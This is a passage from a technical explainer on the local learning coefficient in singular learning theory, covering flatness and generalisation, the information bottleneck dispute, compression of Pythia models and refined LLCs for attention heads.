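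| Trace of the Hessian | Noise variance σ² | Penalty in the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 5 |

The bound is useful for the flat solution but uninformative for the sharp one, because the loss cannot exceed 1 anyway. The sharp solution may still generalise well. Balsubramani finds that a similar guarantee is uninformative at the scale of real networks unless the curvature spectrum is nearly flat across all parameters. He also cites a bound that links flatness to generalisation without depending explicitly on the number of parameters.

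Flatness can also favour the wrong function. Consider a model with two inputs whose coefficients are βⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ², as in the earlier section on sparsity. The correct output is the second input, and the only training example has inputs 1 and 2, so its target is 2. The correct solution, β = (0, 1), has a Hessian trace of at least 16. The solution β = (2, 0) fits the example equally well and can reach the lowest possible trace, 8, so the flattest solution ignores the second input.

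If we measure the second input in units four times as large, its value in the training example becomes 0.5. The flattest solution then uses only the second input and is correct. Which solution is flattest therefore depends on the choice of units. The LLC of the training loss is 1/2 at every solution in both versions, so it favours neither the right function nor the wrong one.

In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness to Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied whether flatter solutions generalise better in two-layer ReLU networks. In some settings, flatness provably implies good generalisation. In others, some of the flattest solutions generalise badly, and algorithms that minimise sharpness find solutions that generalise badly. In a third group of settings, some of the flattest solutions also generalise badly, but the algorithms still find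 ones that generalise well, so something other than flatness must explain their success.

There are also counterexamples outside neural networks. Balsubramani cites a proof that, in some convex problems, flat minima of the training loss can have a large population loss while sharp minima generalise optimally. Any proof that flatness helps must therefore use particular properties of the model and the data.

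### Comparing networks and following one network

Some studies of the LLC and generalisation compare finished networks from separate training runs, while others follow one network through training. A correlation within one run is weaker evidence, because any two quantities that change steadily during training will be correlated.

The correlation between LLC and test performance can also change sign within a run. While a network is first learning, its LLC usually rises as its test loss falls, but later in grokking, the LLC falls as test accuracy improves.

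Larsson describes growing evidence that moving to a more degenerate solution at similar loss is associated with better generalisation. Some of the work he cites shows a different pattern, such as Chen and colleagues' toy model, in which the estimated LLC rose each time the loss fell.

The ResNet18 experiments by Lau and colleagues, described earlier, provide direct evidence from comparing training runs, because the settings that lowered the LLC also raised test accuracy. But they report no correlation coefficient, and the settings could be affecting the LLC in the same way that they affect sharpness. Lau and colleagues say it is unknown whether the link between the learning coefficient and generalisation holds outside Bayesian learning.

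Hennick and De Baerdemacker compared the LLCs of their MNIST networks with how far the weights had moved, but not with test error. They describe low-LLC solutions as better at generalising based on Watanabe's theory. The sinusoidal regression task in the section on grokking is a counterexample when comparing different architectures, because the model that memorised had the lower LLC.

A more informative test would train many networks with identical settings and different random starts, then compare their LLCs with their test losses. The effect in Watanabe's theorem might still be hard to detect. With 50,000 training examples, the theorem predicts that an LLC gap of 100 changes test loss by only 0.002 nats. If the loss has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats across images, the standard error of one network's average loss on 10,000 test images is about 0.005 nats. If low-LLC networks had a much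 lower test loss, most of the difference would have to come from the functions they had learned, which the λ/n term does not describe.

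## What does a fall in measured complexity say about what the network has learned?

A fall in the estimated LLC has at least four possible explanations. The network may now compute a simpler function. It may compute the same function but need precise values for fewer parameters. Weight decay or the optimiser may have rescaled the weights. Or the estimate may have shifted because of how the sampler works. Several of these can be true at once, but they predict different results in further tests.

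| Explanation | Outputs on new inputs | Observation that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler function | Change | A shorter rule than before predicts the outputs |
| Fewer parameters matter | Stay the same | Deleting certain units used to change the outputs and no longer does |
| Rescaled weights | Stay the same | Undoing the rescaling by hand restores the old estimate |
| Shifted estimate | Either | The fall disappears under other sampler settings |

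### Telling the explanations apart

A sensible first check is to repeat the estimate before and after the fall with longer chains and different step sizes, temperatures and pull strengths. In Cai's MNIST networks, the estimate rose or fell between the same two epochs depending on which loss Cai subtracted. A remaining slope in the loss can also distort the estimate. Furman and Lau remove the slope by using the network's own outputs as targets, so if the fall disappears when this is done, the slope is the likely cause.

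Rescaling the weights can lower the estimate even when the sampler works perfectly. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) estimates LLCs for language models with nβ = 30 and a pull strength of γ = 300. For the two-weight network that fits when uv = 1, these settings give an estimate of 0.45 at (u, v) = (10, 0.1). Dividing u by 10 and multiplying v by 10 lowers the estimate to 0.08, although the function is the same and the true LLC is 1/2 at both points. We can run the same test on a ReLU network by rescaling one unit at a time and checking whether the estimate changes.

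If the fall passes both checks, the next step is to compare the network's outputs before and after it on inputs from outside the training set, including unusual ones. Comparing accuracy is not enough, because accuracy can stay the same while the outputs change. If the outputs differ, the function has changed, but it has not necessarily become simpler. To tell whether it has, we need a description of the new function, such as the trigonometric rule that Nanda and colleagues found for modular addition.

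When measured complexity falls but the outputs stay the same, deleting units can show whether fewer parameters matter. Suppose the correct output is always zero, and a network has two tanh units with equal incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights. The units cancel, and the LLC is 1. If all four weights shrink to zero, the output is still zero, but the LLC falls to 2/3. Deleting one unit changes the output before the weights shrink but not afterwards.

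Retraining without weight decay tests whether weight decay caused the fall, but it doesn't show what changed in the network. Weight decay can rescale weights, remove redundant units or change the function, and a fall that depends on it could come from any of these. Similarly, retraining with full batches tests whether the fall required batch noise. Both comparisons work only if the new run reaches a similar loss, because a network that has learned less may have a low LLC for that reason.

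### The dispute over information compression

An earlier dispute about compression shows why these checks matter. The dispute concerned mutual information, which measures how many bits a hidden layer's activity provides about the input or the correct label.

In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained small tanh networks to sort 4,096 patterns of 12 binary inputs into two classes. They used 50 random initialisations and no explicit regularisation. To calculate the information, they divided each unit's output range, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins.

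In Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's experiments, the hidden layers gained information about the labels for the first few hundred epochs, then lost information about the inputs over the following thousands. The second phase began at about the time the gradient noise became larger than the average gradient. They argued that the noise made the weights diffuse randomly, which compressed the representations, and that this compression was largely responsible for the lack of overfitting in deep learning.

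Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) tested each part of this account in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*. They reproduced the result using the original code, then replaced tanh with ReLU. Information about the input now rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. They found the same contrast between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on MNIST, using a different method of estimating information.

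The binning explains this. A hidden layer with continuous activity and no noise typically carries infinite information about a continuous input, so any finite estimate depends on the bins or noise the researcher assumes. As a tanh unit's weights grow, its output gets close to −1 or 1 for most inputs, so most outputs fall in the two end bins. We can calculate the effect for one tanh unit with a standard Gaussian input and 30 bins.

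| Incoming weight | Measured information about the input |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 bits |
| 1 | 4.9 bits |
| 10 | 2.0 bits |
| 100 | 1.2 bits |

As a weight steadily grows, the measured complexity therefore rises and then falls, even though the unit is not learning anything. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby themselves noted that the weights in their networks grew significantly during training.

Saxe and colleagues then removed the batch noise by computing every gradient on the full training set. The tanh networks compressed about as much as before, so batch noise was not necessary for compression. The gradient noise also became larger than the average gradient in networks that did not compress.

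Compression also did not reliably predict generalisation. Tanh networks trained on only 30% of the patterns compressed but still overfitted modestly. Linear networks did not compress, and some of them generalised well while others overfitted badly. In the original experiments, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had already found that when they trained on 5% of the patterns, the compression phase removed information about the labels, and they attributed the overfitting largely to compression.

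Networks can still discard irrelevant information without a separate compression phase. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones. The network's information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, while it was still learning from the relevant ones. Its total information about the input did not fall, so the overall measure did not show this change.

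The theory's originators maintained it in a 2018 revision, reprinted in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which again describes fast fitting followed by slow compression. Later experiments partly supported the theory. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) adapted the estimation method to the network's activity and found compression even in networks without saturating activation functions. The amount of compression varied a lot between random starts, and L2 regularisation, a penalty on squared weights, increased it significantly. Only compression in the last layer correlated with generalisation.

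*Information Bottleneck* (2021) trained networks with such low numerical precision that mutual information could be calculated exactly instead of estimated. The output layer showed both fitting and compression, but ReLU hidden layers did not compress, and larger networks lost no information. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) reviews the dispute and connects measured compression with clustering, in which a layer's responses to different inputs gather into groups. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) similarly reports that the fall in mutual information is essentially geometric, and calls the results for supervised networks inconsistent.

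The original curves were reproducible, but they did not support the general claims about noise and generalisation. The LLC has a better foundation because its exact value is finite and unchanged by rescaling. But its estimate depends on the pull and the temperature, much as the information estimate depended on the bins. A study that reports a falling LLC should vary the pull and the temperature, include a run without batch noise, and measure generalisation separately.

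### What the LLC means in bits

Urdshals and colleagues connect the LLC to minimum description length, the principle that the best model of some data is the one that gives the shortest message describing both the model and the data. A sender and a receiver agree on a network architecture. The sender first transmits the network's parameters, rounded to limited precision, and then the data, encoded using that network's predictions.

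With n examples, the parameters need only be precise enough to bring the loss within about 1/n of its minimum. The settings within that tolerance fill a fraction of parameter space proportional to n^(−λ), up to logarithmic factors, where λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). Specifying that region therefore takes about λ·log₂ n bits. For a million examples, lowering the LLC from 100 to 90 shortens the description by about 199 bits. Urdshals and colleagues prove a version of this result for independent examples drawn from a distribution the model can represent. The bit count assumes the architecture is already known, so a lower LLC does not mean that the function has a shorter description in general.

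They then argue less formally that a network with d parameters needs about (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε) bits per parameter to keep the rise in loss below ε. The argument compares the volume of a rounding cell with the volume of the low-loss region, but a cell can have a small enough volume and still not fit inside the region. For example, if the loss is w₁² and a second parameter w₂ has no effect, the formula gives an extra quarter of a bit per parameter each time ε is halved. A grid with equal spacing in both directions needs an extra half bit per parameter, because it stores w₂ as precisely as w₁.

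Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection by compressing Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. For most methods, they recorded how much compression it took to raise the loss by 0.5.

| Method | Quantity measured | Relation to the estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding the weights | Number of values needed per weight | Rose with the LLC, with R² of at least 0.98 for linear fits to selected checkpoints |
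| Replacing matrices with low-rank ones | Fraction of parameters to keep | Mostly rose, but levelled off late in training for the largest model |
| Adding noise in proportion to each weight | Noise the model tolerated | Mostly fell |
| Adding equal noise to every weight | Noise the model tolerated | No simple relation, probably because the size of the weights changed |
| Removing attention heads, then retraining | Loss at each fraction of heads kept | Curves too irregular to compare |

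The agreement between several methods is stronger evidence that the estimates reflect something real about these models than that they measure degeneracy. The number of bits should be linear in the LLC according to the formula, but the reported fits are linear in the number of values, which is 2 to the power of the number of bits. Small rounding errors also act like random noise, whose effect on the loss depends on the trace of the Hessian, so sharpness could explain part of the correlation.

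The absolute values of the estimated LLCs, which were in the hundreds, cannot be right either. For a model with a billion parameters and an LLC of 500, the formula gives one two-millionth of a bit per parameter at the tolerance of 0.5. Urdshals and colleagues list such unrealistic values among the unsolved problems of LLC estimation.

For most of the models, the LLC rose smoothly across the checkpoints studied. Anything else that rises steadily during training would correlate with it, and the experiment provides little evidence about phases in which complexity falls. Compression is still a useful check on such a phase, because sampling error is a less likely explanation for the fall if the network also becomes easier to compress by several methods. DeMoss and colleagues' compressed file sizes support the late fall in complexity during grokking in this way.

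### Which part of the network changed?

An LLC for the whole network does not show where in the network a change happened. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) narrows the measurement in two ways. To study one component, the researchers let the sampler move only that component's weights. To study one kind of data, they calculate the loss on that data instead of the full training distribution. They can also combine the two.

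They applied this to the two-layer language model whose overall LLC fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500. When they grouped attention heads by the shape of their LLC curves over training, the groups matched the heads' functions. In the second layer, heads with simple functions, such as continuing a repeated pattern or matching brackets, ended with lower LLCs than heads that had memorised many common token sequences.

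Two induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, had nearly the same LLC on ordinary text, but one had a much higher LLC than the other on computer code. When Wang and colleagues disabled each head in turn, the head with the higher LLC mattered more for patterns with punctuation and special characters.

To investigate the stage in which the overall LLC fell, they measured each head's LLC on text generated by a one-layer model, which contains only the simpler token sequences that one layer can predict. During this stage, this LLC began to fall for the first-layer heads that had memorised sequences, but rose for heads in the second layer.

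Wang and colleagues suspected that the first-layer heads were changing function. They disabled one of these heads at step 8,500 and again at the end of training, and this affected different sequences each time. At the end, the head mattered for matching brackets, which a particular second-layer head also did. They then replaced the first-layer heads' signals with average values, but only where those signals fed into the second-layer bracket-matching head. On nested brackets, this began to raise the loss at about the time they had predicted. They also found some sequences whose prediction had moved from the first layer to the second.

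The fall in these heads' LLC therefore reflected some forgetting, but also a change in how tasks were divided. The LLC curves suggested where to look, but ablation and replacement of signals were needed to find out what had happened.

Component LLCs do not add up to the LLC of the whole network. On the curve uv = 1, each weight alone has an LLC of 1/2, and so do the two together, because a change in one can compensate for a change in the other. For the loss w₁²w₂² at the origin, each weight alone has an LLC of 0, but together they have an LLC of 1/2. One component's LLC may therefore fall without changing the total, and the total may fall when no single component's LLC does. Because the true LLCs of a transformer are unknown, Wang and colleagues cannot guarantee that their estimates are accurate, but they have reason to believe that the estimates are in the right order.

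### Why a simpler network may do worse elsewhere

Training loss puts little pressure on a network to keep a mechanism that it rarely needs on the training data. Suppose an exception to a general rule occurs in one example out of 10,000, and ignoring it adds 1 nat to the loss on that example. The average loss rises by 0.0001 nats. If ignoring the exception also lowers the LLC by 10, the free energy formula favours the simpler solution until there are about 1.4 million training examples. If half of the inputs are exceptions when people use the network, ignoring them raises the average loss by 0.5 nats, 5,000 times as much as in training.

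Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues make a general argument of this kind about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Training data may support both the intended solution and a simpler one that is slightly less accurate. The Bayesian posterior favours different solutions as the amount of data grows. If SGD does the same as training proceeds, it may favour the simpler solution for a while. This argument is based on theory rather than experiments.

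In one small experiment, the regression transformer got worse on unusually large inputs as its LLC fell. Hoogland and colleagues describe its two stages of falling LLC as specialisation to the training distribution.

A network can retain a mechanism even when its LLC falls. In the regression transformer, for example, the LLC can fall when a normalisation weight goes to zero, because the precise values of the weights it feeds no longer matter. Those weights can keep their old values, in which case raising the normalisation weight again would bring the mechanism back. Researchers can check whether a mechanism remains by restoring such a weight by hand, or by retraining briefly on examples that need the mechanism and seeing whether it returns faster than it develops in a new network.

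The LLC can also fall when the network has not found a general rule. SGD with weight decay can push a linear network to rank one even when the correct matrix has rank five, which lowers the LLC and makes the predictions worse. In grokking, the evidence for a general rule comes from test accuracy and analysis of the network's mechanism. The falling LLC is consistent with that evidence but would not be enough on its own.
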